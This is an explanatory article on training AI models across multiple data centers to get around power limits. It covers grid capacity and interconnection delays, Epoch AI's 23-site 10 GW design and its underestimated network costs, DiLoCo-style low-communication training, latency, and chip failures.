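# Training AI models across several data centers to get around power limits

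## Why one site may not get enough power, and how a training run is divided

Multi-site training means training one AI model at the same time in data centers at separate locations, connected by optical fiber. Its advocates say that if no single site can supply the several gigawatts of power the largest training runs may eventually need, several smaller sites together might.

A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts (MW), enough for about 750,000 American homes according to *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026). *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the electricity research institute EPRI with forecasts by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the largest training runs of 2025 needed 100 to 150 MW each, and projects that the largest will need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030. The projection combines three growth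 rates. The computing used to train the largest models has grown about 4.2-fold a year. The white paper assumes that hardware will do a third to a half more work per unit of energy each year, and that runs will last 10 to 20% longer each year, which spreads the work over more days. Dividing the first rate by the other two gives growth in peak power of about 2.6-fold a year. The projection assumes that developers keep scaling at the past pace, and EPRI did not model in detail whether anyone could supply the electricity.

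### Power in a country and power at one point

The United States has spare generating capacity, but it is spread across the country, and a data center can use only what transmission lines can deliver to its site. The capacity exists because utilities build the grid for the few hours of highest demand, so many plants are idle for much of the year. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, which outlines a 10 GW training run over 23 sites, cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that new data centers could draw 76 GW from the existing grid if they cut back for about 22 hours a year. When Epoch AI looked for single gas-fired plants with unused capacity, the best it found, at Rock Springs in Maryland, had about 800 MW to spare, roughly 1% of the national estimate.

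Spare capacity at the nearest power plant is only a rough guide to how much power a site can get, since a campus can also draw on distant plants. Transmission lines then limit how much power reaches the site. The highest-capacity corridors in the US, double circuits at 765 kilovolts, carry 6 to 7 GW over long distances, according to Epoch AI. A 5 GW campus supplied by distant plants would use most of one corridor, and a 10 GW campus would need two. Higher capacities are physically possible. China, India and the EU have built high-voltage direct-current lines, some of which carry over 10 GW.

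New lines and new plants take years, and developers complain about the wait more than anything else. Epoch AI puts it at over 55 months for requests above 200 MW, but that figure appears to come from a Berkeley Lab study, reported by Latitude Media, where it describes power plants and batteries waiting to supply electricity to the grid. Data centers, which draw electricity from the grid, go through a different process. The queue for plants still affects them. *Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick, 2026) points out that a region short of generation may be unable to serve a large new customer until new plants are connected. That queue is no shorter now. Power projects that came online in 2025 had taken a median of five years from request to operation, Osmonbekov reports, while data center companies typically ask for power within two.

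Figures for data centers themselves come from single companies and regions. American Transmission Company, a grid owner that Kahrl and Frick cite, expects to spend 6 to 18 months on planning and studies and, where it has to extend a line, another 18 to 60 months on construction, for a total of two to six and a half years. In Virginia, which has the country's largest concentration of data centers, the utility Dominion warned in 2024 of waits of up to seven years, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Face Seven-Year Wait for Dominion Power Hookups*. By March 2026, Google's head of data center energy put the Virginia wait at ten years, according to Reuters' *Wait time to connect to the Virginia power grid climbs* (2026). Another Google executive said that one power company had quoted 12 years for the study alone, according to Techzine. Google wants faster connections, so it has an incentive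 to quote the worst cases. *Large Load Reform*, by Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist, gives a lower maximum of seven years in some regions.

Dominion's longer wait applied to every data center above 100 MW. So a developer who splits a 5 GW campus into ten 500 MW sites has ten large requests to file, and any for sites in Virginia face the same long wait. If splitting saves time, it is mainly because the developer can look for ten places with short waits.

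A utility that builds for one very large customer also takes a financial risk. In an example from Kahrl and Frick, a power plant with fixed costs of $90 million a year serves a data center that pays 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the data center uses the 3,504 gigawatt-hours a year that the utility planned for, each kilowatt-hour costs the utility 4.6 cents (2.6 in fixed costs and 2 in running costs), and the surplus lowers other customers' bills. The fixed costs stay the same if the data center uses less, so once its consumption drops below about 64% of the plan, each kilowatt-hour costs more than 6 cents, and either the other customers or the utility's owners pay the difference. If the data center closes, they have to cover the whole $90 million a year.

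Epoch AI argues that utilities fear this from young companies such as OpenAI, and that a utility could more easily find a new customer for a few hundred megawatts than for several gigawatts. Utilities also have trouble telling which requests are real, because developers may file the same project with several utilities at once. An executive at the insurance firm Marsh told Osmonbekov that utilities are asking developers for more money so that they don't have to cover the costs if a developer withdraws. Texas leaves large customers out of its grid planning until they have signed a connection agreement and made the associated financial commitments.

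Large data centers also strain the grid. According to EPRI, xAI's Memphis data center, which has a peak capacity of about 150 MW, drew 5% of the local utility's peak demand while training Grok 3. That implies a peak of about 3 GW for the whole utility, so a 5 GW campus there would need more power than all its existing customers combined. Computing demand also rises and falls with the calculation, and large clusters can swing by hundreds of megawatts, which grid operators have to balance. Operators had few binding rules to rely on when ESIG, a nonprofit group of grid engineers, published *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads* (2026). A 1 GW data center faced no mandatory reliability standards at the time, although a 20 MW wind plant could face 11.

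The difficulty of finding enough power for a single site depends a good deal on the date. In June 2024 John Ketchum, chief executive of the utility company NextEra, said that technology firms were asking him for sites that could take 5 GW, about the demand of the city of Miami. He said some places could fit 1 GW, but finding one for 5 GW would take some work, in Bloomberg's paraphrase (EnergyNow, *Tech Firms Ask NextEra for Enough Electricity to Power Entire Cities*, 2024). Epoch AI uses the remark to show that power for such a campus is hard to find, and in 2024 it was fair evidence. Two years later, Fortune (2026) reported that Ketchum was describing campuses that plan to grow to 5 GW or more, and BOE Report (2026) reported that NextEra had obtained land in Texas for a power project of more than 5 GW.

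McKinsey's *'A technology company that delivers electricity'* says customers can shorten the wait for a grid connection by paying for their own generation. It puts the wait at "five years or so" for companies that bring none, and says the process is much faster for those that arrive with solar panels or batteries and add gas or nuclear plants later. Other customers accept a connection that the utility may interrupt when the grid is short of power. In June 2026, federal regulators ordered six grid operators to show that their rules let large customers connect quickly without shifting the cost to everyone else. EPRI wrote in 2025 that getting more than a few gigawatts at one site "may be extremely difficult", which still seems about right if it refers to the time and money needed at a given place.

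### How two sites share one training run

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts step by step. At each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, measure how far off its predictions were, and calculate how much to raise or lower each parameter to reduce the error. The list of these adjustments is called the gradient. The chips apply it, and the next step starts from the changed parameters.

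The simplest way to divide a training run between two sites is data parallelism. Each site holds a full copy of the model and processes a share of every batch. Suppose site A has 60% of the chips, site B has 40%, and a batch contains 1,000 passages of text. A takes 600 passages and B takes 400, so that they finish at about the same time, and each computes a gradient from its own passages. For one parameter, A's average gradient might be 0.2 and B's 0.5. The sites then perform an all-reduce, which adds up the gradients from all sites and sends each site the total. Weighted by the number of passages, the result for this parameter is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.32. Both sites change their copies by the same amount, so the copies stay identical.

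In general, if the sites process n_A and n_B passages and arrive at average gradients g_A and g_B, the combined gradient is

g = (n_A · g_A + n_B · g_B) / (n_A + n_B)

Apart from rounding, this is the gradient that a single site would have computed from all 1,000 passages. The model therefore learns the same thing either way, and the distance between sites can only slow training down.

Combining gradients across sites slows synchronous training because neither site can begin the next step until it has the combined gradient, so a delay at one holds up the other. Engineers can reduce the wait by having each site send the gradient for the model's last layers, which is ready first, while it computes the rest. Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo, which Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes, go further by letting the sites' copies of the model diverge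 slightly before merging them, so the result no longer exactly matches single-site training.

With more than two sites, Epoch AI's design arranges the all-reduce as a ring. Each site cuts its gradient into as many pieces as there are sites. The pieces travel from neighbor to neighbor, each site adding its own numbers as they pass, and the completed sums are then passed around the ring to every site. A site may hold many copies of the model on thousands of chips, and the chip maker NVIDIA uses a three-step version to keep the traffic among them off the long link. The chips at each site first add up their gradients, so that each chip holds the site's total for one slice of the gradient. Chips at different sites then exchange and add matching slices, and the chips within each site share the finished slices with each other.

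The gradient has one number per parameter, regardless of batch size. Doubling the batch size therefore doubles the computation without increasing the data sent between sites, which is much of why data parallelism can work across distant sites.

How long the exchange takes depends on the link's bandwidth, which is how much data it carries per second, and its latency, which is how long a signal takes to arrive. Adding bandwidth does not reduce latency. The time for one transfer is roughly the latency plus the amount of data divided by the bandwidth. Epoch AI gives the example of an office internet connection with a bandwidth of 10 billion bits per second and a latency of 0.1 seconds. For a model with 560 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, a gradient at 16 bits per parameter is about 9 billion bits, so it takes about 0.9 seconds to send and another 0.1 seconds to arrive.

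Companies can add bandwidth by laying more fiber. Latency is harder to reduce, because light in glass travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum and takes 5 milliseconds to cover 1,000 km. Real links are slower. NVIDIA measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds between data centers in Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, which are about 1,000 km apart. That is about twice the theoretical 10 milliseconds. Indirect cable routes and equipment along the way probably account for the difference.

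A delay of ten milliseconds each way matters little if the sites exchange data once per step, but it matters a lot for the other methods that large models need, which exchange data many times per step. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each copy is spread over many. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the arithmetic of a single layer and must combine their partial results before the next layer can start. Expert parallelism applies to models whose layers contain many alternative sub-networks, or "experts", placed on different chips. In each of these layers, the chips send each piece of text to the few experts that handle it and then collect the results.

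If either method ran over the link from Chicago to Ashburn, a model with 100 layers would spend about two seconds of every step waiting for signals to arrive, even if it exchanged data only once per layer on the way forward and once on the way back. With data parallelism, the wait would be about a hundredth of a second. Extra fiber would not shorten the two-second wait, and the methods that cause it also need high bandwidth, so engineers keep them inside a site, where the cables are short. Pipeline parallelism is less demanding because it gives each group of chips a block of consecutive layers, and the groups pass data on only where one block ends and the next begins. NVIDIA says both pipeline and data parallelism can run between sites.

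## The case for spreading a run over many sites

The largest AI training clusters reached 100,000 chips in 2024, and companies were preparing clusters of more than 300,000 for 2025. In September 2024, Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024) of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, argued in *Multi-Datacenter Training* that construction times, permits and power were bringing synchronous training at one site to "a breaking point". They wrote that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already carrying out plans to train across several campuses.

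Google was the most concrete example. It had three sites within about 15 miles of each other around Council Bluffs, Iowa, and a fourth some 50 miles away in Lincoln, Nebraska. Light in fiber covers those 50 miles in less than half a millisecond. Patel and colleagues expected the four sites to form a gigawatt-scale cluster by 2026. They also described a plan by Microsoft and OpenAI to link very large campuses across the whole country, which is a harder problem.

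A month earlier, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Sevilla et al., 2024) had compared the two approaches. It projected that by 2030 a single campus would reach 1 to 5 GW and a network of data centers across the US would reach 2 to 45 GW. The campus could support training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP (arithmetic operations, the usual measure of a run's size), and the network could support runs of 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

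The central estimate for the network was about 8 GW. At 15% growth a year, all US data centers together would have about 90 GW of capacity by 2030, and other kinds of computing would use 60 GW. The largest AI company might hold a third of the remaining 30 GW, or 10 GW, and could put 80% of that into one run. A run that kept to the historical trend would need about 6 GW in 2030. That was a little more than the largest single campus in the forecast could supply, although a 5 GW campus could nearly match that run by training for over 300 days.

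These forecasts date from 2024, and the one for single campuses now looks low. The record for power at one data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that pace continued from the 350 MW that xAI's Colossus had in 2025, a single site would reach 5 GW in 2028 or 2029.

### A 10 GW run on 23 sites

Epoch AI's 2025 design is the most detailed version of the case. It places data centers beside 23 gas-fired power plants in the eastern US, from Illinois to New Jersey and south to Georgia, and connects them in a ring with 4,800 km of fiber. Epoch AI lists roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity at each plant and 10,031 MW in total, so a 10 GW run would need nearly all the spare capacity at every plant. The 23 plants are at 21 locations, because two plants in New Jersey are within about a kilometer of each other, as are two in Georgia.

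The sites would hold about 51,000 racks of NVIDIA's GB200 chips, with 72 chips in a rack. Each rack draws about 196 kW, including cooling and other overheads, and can perform at most 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Epoch AI assumes that 30% of this peak speed goes into training the model, in line with earlier large runs. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the total is

51,000 × 3.6 × 10¹⁷ × 0.30 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP

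That is about 100 times the size of Grok 4, the largest run up to then. The 2024 forecast was for more operations with less power because it was based on longer runs and the more efficient chips expected in 2030.

Epoch AI imagines using these operations to train a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. The model has experts like those described above, so each token passes through only 4 trillion of the parameters. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter in use, so the total is 6 × 4 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹⁵, or again about 5 × 10²⁸.

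This model may never be trained. Its data set alone would be four times the size of the indexed web, which Epoch AI estimated in 2024 at about 500 trillion tokens. In practice, Epoch AI expects much of the computing to go into generating synthetic data and into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. Both are easier to divide between sites than pre-training, the first stage, in which the model learns from a very large body of text. Epoch AI assumed that the whole run was pre-training to test the hardest case.

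### How long each exchange may take

The sites have to combine their gradients once per step, so the time available depends on how many steps the run takes. Larger batches mean fewer steps, but only up to a point. A gradient computed from more text is a more accurate guide to how the parameters should change, and beyond what researchers call the critical batch size the extra accuracy barely helps. Work by Bergsma and colleagues suggests that this size grows with the square root of the amount of training data. Extrapolating from their results, Epoch AI arrives at 1.1 billion tokens per batch:

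2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion tokens per step ≈ 1.8 million steps

100 days ÷ 1.8 million steps ≈ 4.8 seconds per step

Epoch AI accepts a delay of 5%, or five days in a run of 100. That leaves about 250 milliseconds for each exchange.

The time for the exchange follows from the size of the gradient. At 16 bits per parameter, 72 trillion parameters make about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million billion bits). In the ring, each link carries roughly this amount in each direction per step. Epoch AI gives every link a bandwidth of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Then

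1.15 petabits ÷ 6 petabits per second ≈ 190 milliseconds

4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km = 24 milliseconds

The switches along the way add less than a millisecond, and the total of about 215 milliseconds is within the limit. If the real cable routes doubled the latency, as on NVIDIA's link between Chicago and Ashburn, the total would be about 240 milliseconds, still within the limit. Epoch AI also assumes that the chips sit idle during the whole exchange, so overlapping the exchange with computation would shorten the delay.

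The result is much more sensitive to the batch size. Halving the batch size would double the number of steps and halve the computing in each, but every exchange would take as long as before, so the delay would double to about 9%. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with batches of at most 63 million tokens, and at that size the exchanges would lengthen Epoch AI's run by almost 80%. However, DeepSeek used far less data for V3, about 15 trillion tokens. The square-root rule gives a critical batch size of about 95 million tokens for that amount, so DeepSeek's choice is consistent with the rule. It is uncertain whether the rule still holds for a data set more than 100 times larger.

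Epoch AI chose a mixture-of-experts model, which made the exchange between sites harder. The sites have to send gradients for all 72 trillion parameters, but each token uses only 4 trillion of them, so the sites do less computing between exchanges. A model that used all of its parameters for every token would send an eighteenth as much data for the same amount of computing.

### What the network would cost

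Connecting all 23 sites would cost about $410 million, less than half a percent of the $90 billion that Epoch AI allows for the data center buildings. The racks of chips would cost another $150 billion. Epoch AI estimates that burying a cable costs about $53,000 per km and that the fiber and its casing add $6,700, so 4,800 km would cost about $290 million. A single standard cable of 144 fiber pairs is enough for a link of 6 petabits per second, which takes about 120 pairs. Each pair carries 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second, each on its own wavelength of light. Each site also needs about 240 network switches at a little over $20,000 apiece, which adds $120 million across all the sites.

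This list seems to leave out the long-distance transceivers. A switch handles electrical signals, and a transceiver plugged into it turns them into light and back. Over tens or hundreds of kilometers, the link needs "coherent" transceivers, which encode data in both the phase and the strength of the light wave. These cost far more than short-range ones. At 800 gigabits per channel, each link has 7,500 channels with a transceiver at each end, so 23 links need 345,000 transceivers.

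The market research firm Cignal AI's *800G coherent pluggable shipments to exceed 1B revenue in 2026* (2025) forecast sales of over 200,000 such modules for more than $1 billion, or roughly $5,000 each. At that price, the transceivers would cost $1.7 billion, about four times as much as everything on Epoch AI's list.

Prices for the previous generation of modules, which are 400-gigabit, show how far off this estimate could be. The design would need 690,000 of them. *Hollow-Core Fiber in Direct-Detection Optical Networks* (2026) gives a price of $1,500 to $2,500 for modules for metropolitan distances, which would bring the total to $1.0 to $1.7 billion. But the average link in the ring is 209 km long and would probably need a more powerful type. One longer-range module, FS's *Customized 400G DWDM Tunable Coherent QSFP-DD*, retails for $10,099. At that price the total would be $7 billion, though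 a company ordering hundreds of thousands would surely pay less.

Distance is a smaller problem. The network equipment maker Juniper rates its 800-gigabit modules for a nominal 450 km with amplifiers along the route. Connecting the five plants in Georgia and South Carolina to the ring requires at least two links that are longer than that, measured in a straight line. The same modules reach 900 km at 600 gigabits, so those two links would need a third more modules, costing roughly $50 million, and some extra fiber.

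Epoch AI estimates in a note that amplifiers would add $500 to $1,000 per km, or at most $4.8 million in all. That looks too low for a cable with so many fibers in use. Light fades as it travels, so builders put up a shelter with amplifiers about every 50 miles, according to the Fiber Broadband Association's *Fiber for Breakfast Week 7* (2026). The ring would need about 60 shelters, each with a two-way amplifier for every one of the 120 fiber pairs. At $5,950 each, the price in the manufacturer Agiltron's catalog *EDFA Amplifiers C-Band*, the amplifiers would cost about $43 million, before the cost of the shelters and their power supply.

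| Item | Epoch AI's estimate | With the missing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Fiber and burying it | $290 million | $290 million |
| Switches | $120 million | $120 million |
| Amplifiers | left out of the total | $43 million |
| Long-distance transceivers | not listed | $1.7 billion |
| Total | $410 million | about $2.2 billion |

The network then costs about five times what Epoch AI calculated. At $2.2 billion, it adds 2.4% to the $90 billion price of the buildings, not less than 1% as Epoch AI claimed. The main conclusion still holds, because the network is cheap compared with what it connects. It costs about 0.9% as much as the buildings and chips together, or 3% if the transceivers are bought at the retail price.

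Getting the parts could take longer than raising the money. The design would use more 800-gigabit modules than Cignal AI expected the whole industry to buy in 2026. Network operators spent $1.8 billion on coherent modules of all speeds in 2025, according to Cignal AI's *Coherent pluggable revenue approaches 2 billion in 2025* (2026), and the modules for this one ring would cost about as much. In Lightwave's *Keeping up with production*, Rob Shore, a marketing executive at the equipment maker Nokia, wrote that lasers were running short and that the modules' signal-processing chips could take more than nine months to arrive, partly because chip factories prioritize AI chips. Cignal AI expects the market to pass $5 billion by 2029, so a developer that ordered early for a run at the end of the decade could probably get enough modules.

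There is a precedent for digging fiber routes of this length. Fierce Network's *Zayo's long-haul business is going gangbusters because of AI* reports that Zayo, a fiber operator, is building six new long-distance routes totaling 3,000 miles for one AI infrastructure company. That is almost exactly the length of Epoch AI's ring.

### What "spare" power means

The design depends more heavily on its power supply. To estimate what a plant could spare, Epoch AI subtracted its average output in 2024 from its maximum output. This average doesn't show when the plant was running. A 1,000 MW plant that ran at full output for half the year and was idle for the rest would count as having 500 MW to spare, although for half the year it would have none. The Rock Springs plant produces only 2% of what it could in a year, but it does so when demand on the local grid is highest. A data center next door could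 use almost all of the plant's capacity for most of the year but would have to give it up during those hours. The plant would also have to run nearly all the time, and a plant built for short peaks may lack the gas supply or pollution permits for that.

The national figure of 76 GW comes with a similar condition. Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Load Growth*, took nine years of hourly demand from 22 grid regions that serve 95% of the country's peak load. To each region they added a constant new load, and whenever the total rose above the highest demand seen in that season, they assumed that the new customers would cut back by the difference. If D is existing demand in a given hour, P the seasonal peak and X the new load, the cutback in that hour is

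max(0, D + X − P)

They then looked for the largest X at which cutbacks averaged 0.25% of the electricity the new load could have used over the years. The total across all regions was 76 GW. With cutbacks of 1%, it rose to 126 GW.

Cutting a quarter of a percent of a year's power is equivalent to switching off for 22 hours, the figure that Epoch AI quotes. Norris and colleagues found that the cutbacks would be spread over about 85 hours a year, in stretches averaging 1.7 hours, and that the new customers would keep at least half their power in 88% of those hours. Even if all of a year's cutbacks fell within the 100 days of a training run, the run would lose the equivalent of 22 hours of computing, or under 1%, as long as the developer gave the affected sites a smaller share of each batch so that the others did not have to wait.

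Moving work between sites helps less when many of them have to cut back at once. Sixteen of Epoch AI's 23 plants are in the territory of PJM, the grid operator for a region that stretches from New Jersey to northern Illinois. Together they account for 7.1 of the 10 GW. Norris and colleagues estimate that PJM could take 13.3 GW of new load at the 0.25% limit, so this one training run would use more than half of it. A heat wave could also force all 16 sites to cut back on the same afternoon.

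Norris and colleagues warn against treating their result as the amount of load the grid can really take. They left out transmission limits and the time power plants need to start up and change their output. But they also left out the reserve capacity that utilities keep above the highest demand on record, which could make the true figure larger. Building next to power plants, as Epoch AI proposes, would ease the transmission problem for most of the year. The data centers would still need an agreement to cut back at peak hours, when the plants' power has to go to other customers.

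Epoch AI doubts that these particular plants would be ready to supply so much power, but treats them as a sign that companies could find similar amounts nearby. It adds that a network can grow past its original plan, because a developer that needs more power can link another site. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large campuses where they can get them, but concludes that AI can probably keep scaling even if utilities cannot or will not supply several gigawatts at one place. It expects power to remain a major challenge, but one that is "unlikely to significantly slow AI scaling".

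## Can the network keep up? Bandwidth, latency and failures

Epoch AI calculated that a 10 GW training run would have about 250 milliseconds for each exchange between sites. Engineers have since tested parts of multi-site training on real network links, with smaller models and far fewer chips.

### Latency

Light in fiber takes 43.2 milliseconds to make a round trip between the US coasts, according to Patel and colleagues, and equipment along the way adds to the delay. They thought this delay would be hard to overcome in standard synchronous training. They also expected latency, more than bandwidth, to be the limit in the long run, because once a trench is being dug from Phoenix to Dallas, laying 1,000 pairs of fiber costs only slightly more than laying 200.

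How much the delay matters depends on how long a step takes. If the sites wait for one round trip per step, the share of time they lose is

latency / (latency + computing time)

A coast-to-coast round trip wastes 8% of the time if each step takes half a second of computing, but only 0.9% if it takes 4.8 seconds, as in Epoch AI's design. Steps get shorter when a developer adds chips without enlarging the batch, and the critical batch size limits how far the batch can usefully grow. Latency could therefore become the limit eventually, but Epoch AI's steps would have to run almost six times faster before the round trip wasted 5% of the time.

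Gandhi, Tandon and colleagues at Microsoft measured a far larger loss in *Improving training time and GPU utilization in geo-distributed language model training* (2024). They used six NVIDIA chips, two in each of three data centers, and emulated long-distance links between the data centers in software. At a latency of 40 milliseconds, data-parallel training took more than 15 times as long as within one data center. For the larger of their two models, the chips spent about 98% of the time on the all-reduce.

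Most of this loss came from how the software used the link. PyTorch, a standard software library for training, opened a single connection between each pair of machines. The sender can transmit only a limited amount of data over a connection before the receiver confirms that it has arrived, so a longer trip slows the transfer. Gandhi and colleagues measured 1,220 megabits per second at 10 milliseconds of latency and 293 at 40. Multiplying speed by latency gives about 12 megabits in both cases, which suggests that the limit on data in transit held the connection back. When they opened several connections at once, they got 5 gigabits per second (Gbps) at any distance, about 17 times the single connection's speed at 40 milliseconds.

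In 2025 NVIDIA published a much larger test of synchronous training, on the link between Chicago and Ashburn, where a round trip takes 21 milliseconds. It trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, first on 3,072 chips in Chicago and then on 1,536 chips in each city. Training across the two sites ran at over 96% of the single-site speed. Utilization, the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that goes into training the model, fell from 51% to 49%.

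The three-step all-reduce described earlier explains part of this result. If 100 chips at a site each hold a gradient for the same part of the model, the site sends one total over the long link instead of 100 gradients. NVIDIA also splits the exchange into chunks and sends them while the chips are still computing. Each site keeps its own set of the training algorithm's running averages of past gradients, so these never have to cross the link.

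This is good evidence that synchronous training works over 1,000 km, since both the model and the link were real. It is weaker evidence about the largest clusters, because NVIDIA sells the equipment and did not report the link's bandwidth, and because the biggest clusters of 2024 had more than 30 times as many chips. With 30 times the chips and the same batch size, the computation in each step would take a thirtieth of the time, but the sites would still have to exchange the same amount of data. To keep that exchange from slowing training, a developer would need larger batches, a faster link or both.

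### Bandwidth

Patel and colleagues considered a model of about 100 trillion parameters. At 4 bytes each, the parameters come to 400 terabytes, or 3.2 petabits. They expected links of 5 petabits per second between campuses in the same region, which would carry the parameters in 0.64 seconds, and concluded that the exchange was not a major bottleneck.

Between regions, however, they assumed only 1 petabit per second, at which the same exchange takes 3.2 seconds. If each step needed 4.8 seconds of computing, as in Epoch AI's design, and the chips did no computing during the exchange, they would be idle 40% of the time. Sending 2 bytes per parameter would reduce this to 25%, and overlapping the exchange with computing would reduce it further.

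Most existing links are far slower than this. Gandhi and colleagues put the typical capacity between data centers at a few hundred gigabits to a few terabits per second. At 1 terabit per second, the gradient of Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model would take 19 minutes to send, after a step of less than five seconds. A developer can build much bigger links, and Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that Google, Cisco and Marvell are targeting networks between regions. The other option is to exchange data less often. Patel and colleagues suggest varying the frequency by distance, with frequent exchanges between buildings on a campus, fewer within a region and fewest across a continent.

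### Training with fewer exchanges

The best-known way to exchange less often is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, who worked at Google DeepMind, let each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of ordinary steps, called inner steps, without contacting the others. Then comes an outer step. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved since the last exchange, and the sites average these movements and apply the result to the copy they all started from:

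Δ = average over all sites of (θ_old − θ_site)

θ_new = θ_old − η · Δ

Here θ_old is the shared value at the start of the round, θ_site is the value a site has reached, and η sets the size of the outer step. Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00, and after 500 inner steps it is 0.90 at site A and 0.94 at site B. The movements are 0.10 and 0.06, so Δ is 0.08. If η is 1, both sites continue from 0.92, the average of their values. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which carries part of the movement from earlier rounds into the current one. Adding momentum gave better models than plain averaging.

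In the main experiment, eight groups of chips trained a model with 150 million parameters and exchanged data once every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, against 15.30 for conventional training with the same amount of computing. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) Waiting longer between exchanges lets the groups' copies of the model drift apart, but going from 50 steps between exchanges to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. The largest model tested was tiny, at 400 million parameters.

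DiLoCo makes exchanges rare but doesn't make them smaller. A model with 12 billion parameters at 16 bits each is 192 gigabits, which takes about 38 seconds to send at 5 Gbps. In the original method, the chips are idle during the transfer.

In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by cutting the model into fragments and exchanging one at a time. With 24 equal fragments, each one is 8 gigabits and takes 1.6 seconds to send at 5 Gbps. The sites keep computing while a fragment is in transit, then merge it into their copies a few steps later. The researchers also found that they could compress the exchanged numbers to 4 bits each without harming the model, which would cut the time per fragment to 0.4 seconds. An extra 43 milliseconds of latency makes little difference because each exchange has several seconds to finish in the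 background.

In simulations of the streaming method, 1 to 5 Gbps was enough to keep the chips computing 95% of the time for models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters. Conventional data parallelism needed 100, 200 and 300 Gbps, respectively. The streaming method's requirement stayed roughly constant because each step takes longer to compute for a larger model, which leaves more time for the exchange. The simulator ignores the network inside each data center, and the researchers only trained models of up to 4 billion parameters.

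Overlap has to be limited because a site keeps training while an update is in transit, so the update is out of date by the time the site merges it. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) gives five steps as the recommended maximum. At 10 gigabits per second, that much overlap raises the share of time spent computing from 85% to 95%, but at 100 megabits per second the share stays at 36%. This is one reason training by volunteers over the public internet is harder than linking data centers.

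If the sites in Epoch AI's design exchanged one of 24 fragments per step, each would have to send about 48 terabits every 4.8 seconds, or 10 terabits per second. That is 600 times less than the bandwidth Epoch AI planned for. At 4 bits per parameter, the rate would fall to 2.5 terabits per second, which some existing links can carry. But only experiments can show whether the model would be as good as one trained synchronously.

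### Slow and broken chips

Patel and colleagues point out that in synchronous training, one chip that runs 10% slow makes the whole run 10% slower. In a run by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, utilization fell from 40% to 30% as more chips slowed down slightly, until engineers removed them and restarted the run. A complete failure is worse because, without special precautions, one broken chip among 100,000 forces all of them to restart from the last saved copy of the model.

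The number of chips matters more here than the number of sites, so a single giant campus has nearly the same problem. If each chip fails independently at the same average rate, then

time between failures in the cluster = time between failures per chip / number of chips

If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds on average. Spreading the cluster over several sites adds the risk that a broken cable will stop a synchronous run at every site.

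*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026), which Google published in April, describes a method that aims to contain such failures. The method divides the chips into groups that never wait for each other. At every step, a program running on ordinary processors collects one of the model's 24 fragments from each group that is ready, combines the copies and sends back the result, which may take up to two steps to arrive. The program gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. When a group fails, the others keep training. After a long failure, the group copies the current state from one of the others before rejoining.

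Going ahead without the slower groups can harm the model. In one test, the team trained a model with 2 billion parameters on eight groups of chips from two different generations, so some groups were slower. When the program waited for all eight, the goodput (the share of cluster time spent on useful training) was 84%. When it went ahead as soon as any one group was ready, goodput rose to 100%, but the model's average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. The team then had the program wait briefly for more groups while the chips kept computing. Goodput stayed at 100%, and the score recovered to 37.0.

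The team also simulated much larger clusters, with each chip failing once a year on average, a rate they describe as aggressive:

| Simulated chips | One group, cannot shrink | One group, can shrink | 8 groups | 16 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 94% | 96% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% | 86% |

The percentages are goodput. A run that "can shrink" drops the failed chips and continues with the rest after a short pause. The fairer baseline for the 88% is 58%, not the 27% in Google's announcement, because Google already had a way to shrink a run. The gain comes from splitting the chips into groups so that a failure interrupts only its own group. Eight groups totaling 1.2 million chips therefore have the same goodput as a single group of 150,000.

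The team had only thousands of chips, but it trained real models under the simulated failures by skipping the work that the failed chips would have done. A 5-billion-parameter model, trained on a trillion tokens at the failure rate of 1.2 million chips, averaged 69.8 on text tasks. A conventionally trained model without failures averaged 70.1.

Groups that can come and go would also suit sites that must cut their power use when the grid is short of power. In an experiment with a 2-billion-parameter model, the team added a fifth group to the usual four for part of the run, to imitate computing capacity that is available only at certain times of day. Training finished 10% sooner. The team estimated that conventional training would have taken 7% longer with the same extra capacity, because it would have lost more time reorganizing and exchanging data than it gained.

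### How far the real runs are from the frontier

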